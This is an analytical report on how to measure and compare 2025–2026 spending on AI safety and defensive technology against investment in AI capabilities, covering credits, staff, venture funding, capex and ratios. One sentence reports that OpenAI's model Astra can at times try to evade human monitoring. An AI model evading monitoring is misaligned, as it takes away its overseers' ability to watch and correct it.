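A company that gives away its own product also sets the price used to value the gift. After the Glasswing credits run out, participants pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens to use Mythos Preview (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). If the credits use the same prices, $100 million in credits buys 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. If Anthropic had set its prices half as high, $50 million in credits would have bought the same number of tokens.

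The cost to the giver is usually lower than the list price. It can be estimated as

cost to the giver = credits at list price × share that recipients use × cost of serving as a share of list price.

If serving a model costs 40 percent of its list price, a billion dollars in fully used credits costs OpenAI $400 million. The 40 percent rate is an assumption, since the labs don't publish theirs. The table applies the same rate to Daybreak, treating the whole billion as credits, and shows how much the 2026 entry depends on the method.

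| Way of valuing Daybreak | Calculation | Entry for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole announcement | none | $1 billion |
| Steady use until year-end, at list price | $1 billion × 0.66 | $660 million |
| The same use, at serving cost | $660 million × 0.4 | $264 million |
| The same, if recipients use only half | $264 million × 0.5 | $132 million |

OpenAI also sells Daybreak's basic tier to verified government bodies at half the commercial price. A city that uses $100 of the service at list price pays $50, and at the assumed rate OpenAI spends $40 to provide it. Measured by list price, the city has received a $50 gift, even though OpenAI has made $10 after costs. Since "subsidized" can mean free or just cheaper, some of the billion may be discounts like this.

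One argument for the higher valuation is that when computing power is scarce, a lab that serves a water utility may have to turn away a customer who would have paid full price, which makes its true cost close to the list price. A third possible measure is what the utility would have paid. This could be far below the other two, because an organization that can't afford a security specialist probably wouldn't have bought $100,000 worth of model access. The cost to the giver is the best measure for a comparison with capability spending, because that figure also measures what companies spend.

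#### Whether to count it

The case for counting in-kind support is that it goes to organizations that need help with security. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026), operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their defenses. If a charity gave a utility cash and the utility spent it on Daybreak, the grant would count as defense funding, so it seems inconsistent to exclude the same service when OpenAI provides it directly.

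But recipients can spend credits only on using AI models. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* warns of a flood of AI-discovered flaws reaching open-source maintainers who are already under strain. The foundation distributes part of Anthropic's donation, so it has an interest in the matter, but the worry is reasonable. Credits help maintainers find more flaws and draft repairs, while cash can pay for the hours needed to check them. Glasswing offers up to $25 in credits for every dollar in cash.

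Some of the recipients are wealthy. Glasswing's launch partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't give separate credit figures for them and for the more than 40 other organizations with access. Credits that help Microsoft secure its own products resemble a trial offer to a large customer. The smaller OpenAI programs are easier to classify. For example, after attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help.

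Money from these companies should not be entered as zero even if they are paying to limit a danger they helped create, since a patched water system is harder to attack whatever the donor's motives were. On the day OpenAI announced the billion, it also presented its new model Astra, which The Straits Times reported can at times try to evade human monitoring. That is a good reason to look closely at how OpenAI values its gift.

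Several offers may overlap. OpenAI also promises up to $25 million in credits to customers of Amazon's cloud service in essential industries. Each customer can receive $50,000, so the full amount would cover 500, and the credits expire at the end of March 2027. OpenAI does not specify whether this money is part of the billion, so it is safer to leave it out.

The announced credits and services from Daybreak, Glasswing and the August fund come to $1.135 billion. Adding them would raise the middle total for 2026 from $215 million to $1.35 billion, more than six times as much. Counting only Daybreak's expected use in 2026 and applying the 40 percent serving cost reduces the addition to about $320 million, which would make the total two and a half times as large. Even the $320 million is probably too high, because it assumes that recipients use all of Anthropic's credits before the end of the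 year.

Including the cash gifts barely changes the defense total. Willison (2026) relays an announcement that Anthropic will give the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, partly for security and partly for its general work. (The gift of the same size to the Apache Software Foundation is separate.) Counting half of the Python money for 2026, plus the $4 million from Glasswing, adds $4.75 million, or about 2 percent of the middle total. Yet the case for counting company money is strongest for these gifts, because their value is undisputed and they go to organizations that protect software for everybody.

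### Safety and security staff inside the labs

Frontier labs employ people to make their models reliable, prevent misuse and keep intruders out. The labs don't publish what this costs, so outsiders have tried to count the people. One attempt is Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The Mint reprint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that 373 people work full time on safety across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is a little over 3 percent of the four labs' more than 11,000 employees.

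Olson had asked the labs for figures, and when they declined, she turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The count of 373 therefore includes some people who are not ordinary employees, but the search must also have missed staff who describe their work vaguely or have no public profile.

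OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but none supplied a better number. Anthropic argued that the count of 119 for its staff misses people throughout the company whose daily job is to reduce risks. Headcounts do have this problem, because an engineer who spends two days a week on safeguards counts as either one person or none, when 0.4 would be more accurate. The labs could settle the question by publishing their own counts.

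A headcount becomes a sum of money when multiplied by the yearly cost per person:

- At $300,000 each, 373 people cost $112 million.
- At $500,000 each, they cost $187 million.
- At $1 million each, they cost $373 million.

These assumed rates are meant to cover pay, shares and overhead. At the middle rate, Anthropic's 119 people would cost about $60 million. The estimates exclude computing power, which may be the larger expense. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of very capable AI, but it dissolved the team within a year. If a lab spent $10 billion a year on computing and used a fifth of it for safety research, that share would cost $2 billion, more than ten times the middle estimate for the staff of all four labs.

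Publications offer another way to check how much of the labs' effort goes to safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures the safety share of the research they publish, but warns that this may have little to do with what one wants to know. A lab may publish its safety work freely and keep its capability research secret, in which case safety's share of its papers would exceed safety's share of its spending. Publication counts can't replace a budget, but they may still help to track changes at a single lab over time.

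The argument for counting AI labs' internal staff is that they do some of the same work that charities fund. Coefficient's grants for research on controlling AI models count as AI safety funding, and the same research is still safety research when a lab pays for it. But this is a reason to count the money as AI safety funding, not as funding for defensive technology. Paying staff to protect the lab's own network is ordinary security spending, and work that makes a model follow instructions better also makes the model easier to sell.

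If the capability total includes everything a lab spends on research, it already includes the lab's safety teams, so moving $187 million to the defense total requires subtracting it from the capability total. The subtraction would barely affect a capability total in the hundreds of billions, but the addition would nearly double the middle defense total for 2026, from $215 million to about $400 million. Adding the same $187 million to the high defense total, which includes AI safety, would raise it by only about 9 percent.

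### Venture investment in defensive start-ups

Some venture-backed startups make defensive technology. In 2025, Valthos, which develops software to detect biological threats, announced $30 million in funding. Red Queen Bio, which works on defenses against AI-designed pathogens, announced a $15 million round led by OpenAI. Counting both would increase that year's middle total from $74 million to $119 million.

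Irregular, which tests the security of AI models, announced $80 million in funding in the same year. It does AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems behave as intended and resist misuse. It belongs mainly under AI safety, as do the Cybench hacking tests.

Venture investment in the whole cybersecurity sector exceeded $10 billion in 2025, according to commercial databases such as Crunchbase. That is at least 135 times the middle total. A full figure for 2026 won't be available until the year's funding rounds have closed. There is no reliable total for AI-based defense alone in either year. Nearly every security company now advertises some use of AI, so a database that selects companies by the words on their websites will mostly measure marketing trends.

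There is a fair case for counting this money. It pays engineers to build protective products, often at a stage when no bank would lend to the company. A successful start-up can also use its sales revenue to keep improving its product, whereas a grant-funded project has to keep finding new grants. If the question is how much money is going into better defenses, it would be strange to count a $1 million grant for a pathogen detector but ignore a $30 million investment in one.

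However, adding investments to grants is misleading. A company may take two or three years to spend the money from one round, and it may spend much of it on salespeople. In some rounds, founders or early investors sell some of their shares, and the money from those sales never reaches the company's budget. Because investors expect a return, the product goes to customers who can pay. Some money could also be counted twice. Coefficient's share purchases could appear both in its own accounts and in a total for venture rounds, and when OpenAI invests in a biosecurity company, the money may already be part of a figure for what OpenAI spends.

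This line excludes military start-ups because armies buy most of their products for fighting. These start-ups raised $7.7 billion in ten months of 2025, more than 100 times the middle total for the year. Chatham House puts total private defense investment in 2025 above $48 billion, driven by large funding rounds for companies that make AI and autonomous drones. A company that sells both drones and network protection is harder to classify. Unless it publishes separate figures for each, the cautious choice is to leave it out and name it in a note.

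### What organizations spend on information security

The money that companies, governments and other organizations spend on securing their own information is by far the largest candidate for inclusion. In July 2025, the research firm Gartner forecast worldwide spending of $213 billion for 2025 and $240 billion for 2026, up from $193 billion in 2024. These figures cover security software, services such as consulting and monitoring, and equipment that protects networks. Gartner bases its technology spending forecasts largely on vendors' sales. It made the 2026 forecast before the year began, so a newer one may have replaced it.

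Totals based on sales count what customers pay vendors. They leave out the salaries of an organization's own security staff and the time volunteers spend repairing open-source software, so in that respect they are too low. But they also include a great deal of routine protection against fraud and stolen passwords that organizations were buying long before anyone worried about AI-enabled attacks.

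Some of this spending clearly pays for defensive technology, since the definition doesn't exclude products that people buy for themselves. Buyers can also protect others without intending to. When a bank's supplier finds a flaw in a common program and the developer fixes it, every user of the program benefits. A company that keeps criminals out of its servers also prevents them from using those servers to attack others.

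Most of the benefit still goes to the buyer. When a bank pays to monitor its own network, a nearby hospital is no safer. Security spending therefore tends to follow the ability to pay. A rural water utility may be as important to its customers as a bank, but it has less to spend and may not have a full-time security specialist. Hospitals and utilities account for some of the $240 billion, but the total does not show how much they spend or whether what they buy is enough.

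Volunteers or nonprofit foundations often maintain open-source programs that the largest companies depend on, as Anthropic notes in explaining its August fund. A company can spend millions on products that protect the systems running this software and pay nothing to the people who write it. Gartner's total includes that spending but not the maintainers' unpaid work. Anthropic's gift to the Python Software Foundation is $750,000 a year for a language used all over the world, and the foundation called the total gift a landmark.

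Counting all information security would make the defense total for 2026 more than 1,100 times the middle estimate by adding purchases that mostly have nothing to do with AI. Because the hyperscalers' capital spending is also in the hundreds of billions, the spending ratio would drop to single digits, and a reader might wrongly conclude that defense was nearly keeping pace with AI investment. Like the total that includes biodefense, this one measures protection in general rather than the response to AI.

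### Reporting the four kinds of money

The defense total should keep its original meaning, with each kind of company money on a separate line below it:

| Separate line | 2025 | 2026 | Note to print beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-kind support from AI companies | no figure | $1.135 billion announced; about $320 million at estimated cost | Period covered, expected use and assumed serving cost |
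| Safety and security staff in four labs | no figure | about $187 million | March headcount at $500,000 per person, without computing power |
| Venture investment in cybersecurity start-ups | over $10 billion | no full-year figure | Covers the whole sector, not only AI-based defense; excludes military start-ups |
| Information security worldwide | $213 billion | $240 billion | Forecast of July 2025; mostly protects the buyer |

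The $4.75 million in cash from Anthropic can be listed separately, beside the in-kind line. The venture line does not include the biosecurity and AI assurance companies named above. Their funding rounds are better listed individually until someone publishes a reliable total.

The four lines overlap, so they should not be added together. A start-up spends its investors' money on a product, and its customers' payments for that product appear under information security. Credits from Glasswing may help a security vendor improve software it sells to the same customers. Anyone who includes one of the lines in the spending ratio should name it, remove any part already in the capability total, and report the ratio with and without it.

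## Counting investment in AI capabilities

Large companies publish more about their spending than most charities do, so the data on capability investment are better than the data on defensive funding. Deciding what to count is harder. People who compare the two generally use hyperscalers' capital expenditure, venture investment in AI companies, or frontier labs' research spending. For 2025, the largest of these figures is at least 25 times the smallest.

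### Hyperscaler capital expenditure

The four hyperscalers' capital expenditure was about $410 billion in 2025, according to the Financial Times. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own forecasts for 2026 after their July to September results. The figure for Microsoft's spending in that quarter comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

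| Company | Spent, July to September 2026 | Guidance for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | about 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 135–145 |
| Sum | 210.2 | 720–740 |

Companies revise their guidance during the year, so a quoted figure needs a date. Guidance totaled at least $640 billion in January 2026 and between $720 billion and $745 billion by July. In October, Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, while Microsoft cut its forecast by the same amount because suppliers were late delivering capacity.

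For 2027, Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but neither has given a number. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. Analysts expect well over $1 trillion, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), but they count Oracle as a fifth company.

#### Why the counts differ

Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports $207 billion for the quarter in which Fitzgerald counts $210 billion. Finance leases, long rental contracts that accountants treat much like purchases, may explain the difference. Fitzgerald includes them in Amazon's quarterly figure, but Amazon's guidance covers cash spending, so his figures for the four quarters may not add up to the guidance.

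A difference of $3 billion hardly matters for the total, but definitions can change growth rates considerably. Understanding AI reports that the five companies spent $230 billion in the quarter, 118 percent more than a year earlier, which implies about $106 billion for the third quarter of 2025. Yet Business Standard gives $113 billion for only four of the five in that same quarter. The two counts must define capital expenditure differently, so a growth rate calculated from one year of each would be meaningless.

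Fiscal years cause a similar problem. Microsoft's begins in July, so its first quarter is July to September, and its annual accounts cover half of one calendar year and half of the next. But its guidance of $170 billion is for calendar 2026, so it is comparable with the others.

#### How much of it is for AI

The $207 billion that Business Standard describes as AI-related includes Amazon's spending on warehouses. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion. Removing the other $27.6 billion leaves about 87 percent of the four-company total. Much of that 87 percent is certainly for AI, as Alphabet's executives told investors of their own spending, but some pays for ordinary cloud computing. If AI accounts for 80 to 90 percent of it, AI's share of the four-company total is 70 to 78 percent.

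If three-quarters of the spending is for AI, that would be about $310 billion of the 2025 total and $550 billion of the 2026 guidance. The 80 to 90 percent share is an assumption, and the true share was probably lower in 2025 than in 2026.

Capital expenditure also leaves out buildings that a company uses but doesn't own. Meta has a 20 percent share in data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and it will start leasing them in 2028 and 2029. Other owners will pay the remaining $32.8 billion, so Meta's capital expenditure won't include it.

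Annual totals also depend on when spending is counted. Alphabet expects servers and networking equipment to last about six years. If it buys $6 billion of servers in 2026, the full amount counts as capital expenditure that year, although the machines may run until 2032. A three-year grant for defensive technology can likewise be counted entirely in the year it is awarded.

This measure works for questions about construction, such as how quickly the hyperscalers are adding data centers or how much electricity they may need. It is a poor guide to how much companies spend on improving models, because they use the same machines to train models and to answer customers' questions.

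### Venture investment

Venture investment in AI companies worldwide exceeded $200 billion in 2025, according to commercial databases such as Crunchbase. There is no full-year figure yet for 2026. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, according to Lider's *Utrka prihoda* (2026). These two rounds total $187 billion, not far below the 2025 figure for the whole industry.

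Funding rounds are so large that the yearly total depends heavily on when a few labs raise money. If OpenAI had closed its round three months earlier, $122 billion would have counted toward 2025 instead of 2026, with no difference in the work done. The rest of the total covers every kind of AI company, including some defensive start-ups that are also listed separately.

Headlines about funding rounds also mix different amounts. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's May round valued the company at $965 billion, including the new money. That valuation is the price of all the company's shares, of which investors in the round paid only $65 billion.

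The amount a company has promised to invest can also differ from the amount it has paid. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports about $18 billion invested and up to $15 billion more promised. Both pairs of figures add up to $33 billion, so the most likely explanation is that Amazon had paid another $5 billion of what it had promised.

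Even money that has reached a lab may remain unspent. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. Anthropic has been able to keep so much partly because revenue from customers, which was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, now covers most of its costs. Venture investment can therefore be far above or far below a lab's spending in a given year.

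A stock market listing also raises new capital for a company, but venture databases normally don't count it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026) describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Existing shareholders planned to sell another 24 million shares, but that money doesn't count as investment in the company because Anthropic would not receive it.

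Venture investment is the right measure of how much money investors are putting into AI companies, but it gives little information about what those companies did with the money during the year.

### What frontier labs spend on research

Frontier AI labs mostly rent computers that other companies own, although some commentators refer to "frontier-lab capex". CNA lists Anthropic's computing costs as fees to cloud providers, data center rent, equipment leases and energy bills. Such rent is generally an operating expense, and the company that bought the machines records the capital expenditure.

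SpaceX, which merged with the lab xAI in February 2026, is an exception because it owns large data centers and also rents them out. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay more, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available.

#### Anthropic's accounts

Of the three measures, labs' research spending comes closest to a strict total for investment in capabilities. Anthropic's *S-1*, the prospectus for its listing, became public on October 26, 2026, and shows these costs in unusual detail. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on computing and infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $18.8 billion out of $34.5 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic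 suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

Anthropic runs its computers as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it divides them between research and customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates the division from the expense categories in the prospectus. It takes total computing costs and subtracts the cost of serving paying customers and the most that free access to Claude could have cost. The remainder is a minimum estimate of spending on training, research and internal use.

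| Use of computing | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| All computing and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |

The share for training, research and internal use rose from about half to about two-thirds. This estimate includes some internal use that is not research, such as employees using Claude for office work, but leaves out researchers' pay.

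Customers may have taken a larger share of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts computing costs for the quarter at nearly $10 billion. About half, $5.0 billion, went on short-term contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic buys this more expensive capacity when demand exceeds what it has reserved.

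Other lines in the accounts are less suitable. Operating expenses include sales costs and $2.1 billion for a program that matches employees' donations. Using the whole $34.5 billion would count charitable giving as investment in AI capabilities, and some of those donations might later appear in the defense total too.

The net loss is an even more misleading measure of investment. Anthropic lost $104.0 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that came from a rise in the value of notes that investors can exchange for shares, and of similar instruments. The notes became more valuable because Anthropic did, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss even though it involved no spending.

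#### OpenAI and the other labs

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but the journalist Ed Zitron reported on its audited accounts for 2025 and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarizes the accounts as showing $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. The $34 billion overstates research spending because it also covers sales, administration and serving hundreds of millions of users.

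Estimates from leaks can also be too low. Before Anthropic's prospectus, Epoch AI had to work from a projection that the company would lose $5.2 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion. That implies costs of $9.7 billion, almost $3 billion less than the operating expenses Anthropic later reported. Part of the gap exists because the projected loss excluded depreciation.

The published cost of training a single model is a much worse substitute, because a lab runs many experiments and trains many smaller versions before the final run that produces a model for release. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took about 12 percent of research computing at the Chinese developer MiniMax, with a plausible range of 6 to 24 percent. The estimate does not count MiniMax's video models among the final runs. The share at OpenAI was similar. At 12 percent, research computing costs about eight times as much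 as the final runs.

A rough total for OpenAI and Anthropic is possible if half to two-thirds of computing at both labs goes to research:

- In 2025 Anthropic's $7.33 billion gives $3.7 billion to $4.9 billion for research. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, about $17 billion, give $8.5 billion to $11.3 billion. The sum is about $12 billion to $16 billion.
- In 2026 Anthropic would spend about $28.7 billion on computing if the fourth quarter matched the third. You finds that OpenAI's computing costs have been tripling each year, which would bring $17 billion to $51 billion. The same shares give about $40 billion to $53 billion for the two labs.

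The OpenAI half of the estimate is much less certain than the Anthropic half, because some of the payments to Microsoft may be a share of revenue instead of rent, OpenAI also rents from other suppliers, and its growth may not have continued at the same rate. Both totals are also too low for the industry, because they omit staff pay and every other lab. Google and Meta also train frontier models, but most of their research spending is hard to separate from the rest of their accounts.

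#### Research and customer service

The same estimates give an idea of how much hyperscaler spending serves customers. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Smaller developers and companies that run freely available models use much of the rest, and some goes to other kinds of AI, such as systems that recommend videos. If the five had half and used two-thirds of it for research, their research would take a third of all AI computing. A third of the hyperscalers' AI spending in 2026 is about $180 billion.

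That is an illustration, since Anthropic's split may not be typical and the hyperscalers don't own all the world's AI computers. But it suggests that most of the $720 billion to $740 billion pays for something other than frontier research.

A total for investment in AI capabilities should leave out spending on running models for customers, though a total for the whole AI industry should include it. A company that answers twice as many questions with the same model has not made the model more capable. One could argue for counting this spending because attackers can only use models that somebody runs and revenue from customers pays for further research, but defenders use the same service.

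### Counting the same dollar twice

Suppose investors give a lab $10 billion. The lab pays a cloud company $8 billion for computing, and the cloud company spends $6 billion of that on chips. Adding venture investment, the lab's costs and the cloud company's capital expenditure gives

10 + 8 + 6 = $24 billion,

although only $10 billion entered the chain. Looking at where the money ends up confirms this. The lab keeps $2 billion for salaries or savings, the cloud company keeps $2 billion for electricity, staff and profit, and the chip maker receives $6 billion.

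The overlap grows when the cloud company is also the investor. If the cloud company supplied the $10 billion, it would get $8 billion back as rent and then spend $6 billion on chips. Its net outlay would be $8 billion, one-third of the $24 billion total from adding the three payments.

Amazon and Google are both investors in Anthropic and suppliers to it. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion. Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 and, according to Rijo's account of the November update to the prospectus, to pay Google about $121.3 billion. Amazon and Google buy chips and build data centers partly to meet Anthropic's demand.

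In practice, nobody can remove the overlap by subtracting one total from another. A cloud company may buy chips in 2025 and collect rent on them until 2031. It also rents the same data centers to other customers, and the lab pays part of its rent from sales. The solution is to use one measure at a time and never add the totals together.

A single measure can still leave money out. In some deals, a company set up only for the deal borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. One such deal, called Big Sky, raised $35 billion, and in October the chip maker Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion. Epoch AI explains that banks, insurers and other institutions lend the money up front because suppliers such as Broadcom and Google back Anthropic's future payments. The loans are not venture investment, and the chips don't appear in the four hyperscalers' capital expenditure. Only Anthropic's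 rent will show up in the three measures, spread over several years.

### Yearly spending and multi-year plans

The largest figures in news stories about AI are usually plans or contracts that cover many years. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares a reported $750 billion computing plan at OpenAI with $517 billion at Anthropic. OpenAI's plan runs to 2030, which comes to $150 billion a year if the spending is spread evenly over the five years from 2026. Comparing the full $750 billion with one year's grants makes the gap look five times too large. Even $150 billion is probably too high for 2026, because OpenAI's spending is growing and more of the total will be spent in the later years. Its total costs in 2025 were only $34 billion.

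A small slip can produce the same error. In September 2026, Reuters reported on a draft of Anthropic's prospectus. In Business Standard's version of the story, the company plans to spend $518 billion on computing and infrastructure "in coming years". The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) has "in coming year", and its summary repeats the mistake as "next year". Spending $518 billion in one year would be about 41 times Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026) correctly gives the period as the next decade.

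Anthropic's later filing makes it possible to convert its purchase and lease commitments, which had grown to $895.4 billion by November, into a yearly figure. CNN Chile reports that about half, $447.5 billion, is due before the end of 2030, and $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Even that yearly figure, less than 8 percent of the total, covers computing for customers as well as research, and most of it belongs to 2027.

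Contract totals also combine firm commitments with weaker ones. Tom's Hardware's total of roughly $800 billion for the deals in the October prospectus includes minimums, upper limits and estimates. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion whether or not it uses the computers, but it can leave the SpaceX contract, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

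Hyperscalers also have long-term commitments. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its full-year capital expenditure guidance. Adding these to the labs' contracts would overstate annual investment, because the commitments span several years. It would also count some money twice, because some of Alphabet's purchases will serve the same labs that have promised to pay it.

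### The three measures compared

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of the four hyperscalers | about $410 billion, of which perhaps $310 billion for AI | $720–740 billion in guidance, of which perhaps $550 billion for AI | How much are the largest cloud companies building? |
| Venture investment in AI companies | more than $200 billion | no full-year figure; $187 billion in two rounds | How much are investors betting on AI companies? |
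| Research computing at OpenAI and Anthropic | about $12–16 billion | about $40–53 billion | How much computing do two leading labs buy to make their models more capable? |

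## Computing the ratio and checking published ones

The hyperscalers' capital expenditure in 2025, about $410 billion, was roughly twice the forecast for worldwide information security spending that year and more than 7,000 times the lowest total for defensive technology. Both divisions are correct, but they answer different questions. A useful calculation therefore starts by fixing the question:

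1. State the question in one sentence that names both kinds of money, such as "How much do the largest cloud companies invest for every dollar that charities give to AI safety?"
2. Match the year and the region.
3. Match like with like, which means research with research or total with total.
4. Divide the capability total by the defense total.
5. Give a range. The low end is the smallest plausible capability total divided by the largest plausible defense total, and the high end is the largest divided by the smallest.
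6. Say which choice moves the result most.

It is easy to compare figures from different years by mistake, because companies announce capital spending in advance, while most charities report grants afterwards. Taking the newest firm figure for each side pairs 2026 guidance with 2025 grants, which gives a ratio of nearly 1,300 to 1 for AI safety funding. Using 2026 for both gives about 390 to 1.

Even a careful news story can leave it unclear which region a spending figure covers. Fortune (2026) reported in February that analysts expected capital expenditure on AI in the United States alone to exceed $600 billion this year. The four hyperscalers' own guidance already totaled at least $640 billion, including data centers they build abroad. The $600 billion may therefore be what American companies spend worldwide, which would matter to anyone dividing it by a purely American defense budget.

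Capital expenditure buys buildings and machines, whereas AI safety grants pay mostly for people's work. Comparing research spending would mean setting those grants against what labs spend on developing models. Comparing total spending would mean setting all the money that goes into AI against all the money that goes into protection, including what governments and companies pay. Dividing an industry's total by charitable grants is still legitimate for someone who wants exactly that ratio, but the result will be high partly because it compares a whole industry with a small number of donors.

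### AI safety grants and capital expenditure

The 13 funders in Manifund's bulletin add up to $566 million for 2025 and $1.852 billion for 2026. The midpoint of the hyperscalers' guidance for 2026 is $730 billion, so:

- 2025: 410 / 0.566 = about 720 to 1
- 2026: 730 / 1.852 = about 390 to 1, if the funders pay all the grants they expect to make

Small corrections to the list of funders hardly matter. With $0.55 billion and $1.78 billion instead, the ratios would be about 745 and 410.

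The ratio fell by nearly half from 2025 to 2026 because AI safety funding grew by a factor of 3.27 while capital expenditure grew by a factor of 1.78. Since 1.78 / 3.27 = 0.54, the 2026 ratio is 54 percent of the 2025 ratio.

Most of the 2026 funding figure is a forecast, but the ratio would fall from its 2025 level even if funders gave somewhat less than forecast. At the 2025 ratio, $730 billion of capital expenditure corresponds to about $1.0 billion in grants, so the ratio falls if funders give more than that. Even the cautious estimate of $1.28 billion is above that amount. It counts Coefficient Giving's estimated payments instead of its commitments and reduces the figures for two other funders. Comparing the two years fairly requires the same correction to Coefficient's 2025 commitments, which lowers that year's total to about $417 million. The ratios are then about 980 for 2025 and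 570 for 2026.

Meanwhile, the gap in dollars grew from about $409 billion to $728 billion. People can therefore cite the same four numbers to argue either that AI safety is catching up or that it is falling further behind.

The ratio is the better figure for judging claims about proportion, such as the claim that donors have failed to respond to the AI boom. Here the ratio counts against that claim. The gap in dollars is better for judging claims about competition for scarce resources. If a charity-funded institute and an AI company both want to hire the same engineer or rent the same cluster of chips, the company's extra billions help it outbid the institute, even if the institute's own budget has tripled.

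The gap, however, is nearly useless as a measure of progress on defense. It almost equals the capability total, because subtracting one or two billion dollars from several hundred billion changes very little. Charities would have had to give about $321 billion to AI safety in 2026 to keep the gap at its 2025 level, but only $1.0 billion to keep the ratio at its 2025 level. A campaigner who judges donors by the gap would have to call almost any realistic increase in giving a failure.

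### Other defense totals

The middle estimate for defensive technology alone was $74 million in 2025 and $215 million in 2026, which gives ratios of about 5,500 and 3,400. The low estimates give ratios of about 7,300 and 6,800.

Because the denominators are so small, modest changes to them can shift these ratios a lot. The $215 million includes an assumed $65 million for the OpenAI Foundation. Without it, the 2026 ratio would be about 4,900, so this assumption accounts for roughly two-thirds of the apparent fall since 2025. Two biosecurity start-ups, Valthos and Red Queen Bio, announced $45 million in investment in 2025. Counting it would lower the 2025 ratio to about 3,400, the same as in 2026, and remove the fall altogether.

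Counting the discounted and free services that AI companies give defenders would also lower the ratio. At their estimated cost of $320 million, the 2026 ratio would fall from 3,400 to about 1,400. At the $1.135 billion the companies announced, it would fall to about 540. The companies provide these services partly from data centers included in the capability total, so some money is counted twice, but subtracting all $1.135 billion from that $730 billion total would barely change the ratio.

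Adding the three American biodefense programs reduces the ratio much further and also reverses its direction:

- 2025: 410 / 2.89 = about 140 to 1
- 2026: 730 / 3.04 = about 240 to 1

Grants for defensive technology nearly tripled, but they are a small part of the denominator. Most of it is the 2024 biodefense appropriation, which the calculation uses for both years, so part of the rise in the ratio comes from the method. The result would differ if Congress had appropriated much more for 2026, but holding the appropriation constant is a reasonable assumption for long-running programs. The more a defense total consists of old, steady budgets, the more closely the ratio will follow the growth of AI investment.

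The broadest count here of charitable and government money also includes AI safety grants and the British biosecurity lab. It gives a ratio of about 120 for 2025 and 150 for 2026.

The ratio falls to single digits when the denominator is worldwide information security spending, which Gartner forecast at $213 billion for 2025 and $240 billion for 2026. The ratios for those years are about 1.9 and 3.0, or about 1.5 and 2.3 if only capital expenditure on AI is counted. This is nearly a comparison of total with total, though the security figure covers the whole world and the capability figure covers only four companies. It is a fair answer to the claim that the world spends almost nothing on protecting computers, but it doesn't measure preparation for AI-enabled attacks.

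### Research computing as the capability total

Labs' research spending is more similar to AI safety funding than data center construction is. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent an estimated $12 billion to $16 billion on research computing in 2025, and the estimate for 2026 is $40 billion to $53 billion. Dividing these estimates by the funder bulletin's sums gives a ratio between 21 and 28 for 2025 and between 22 and 29 for 2026.

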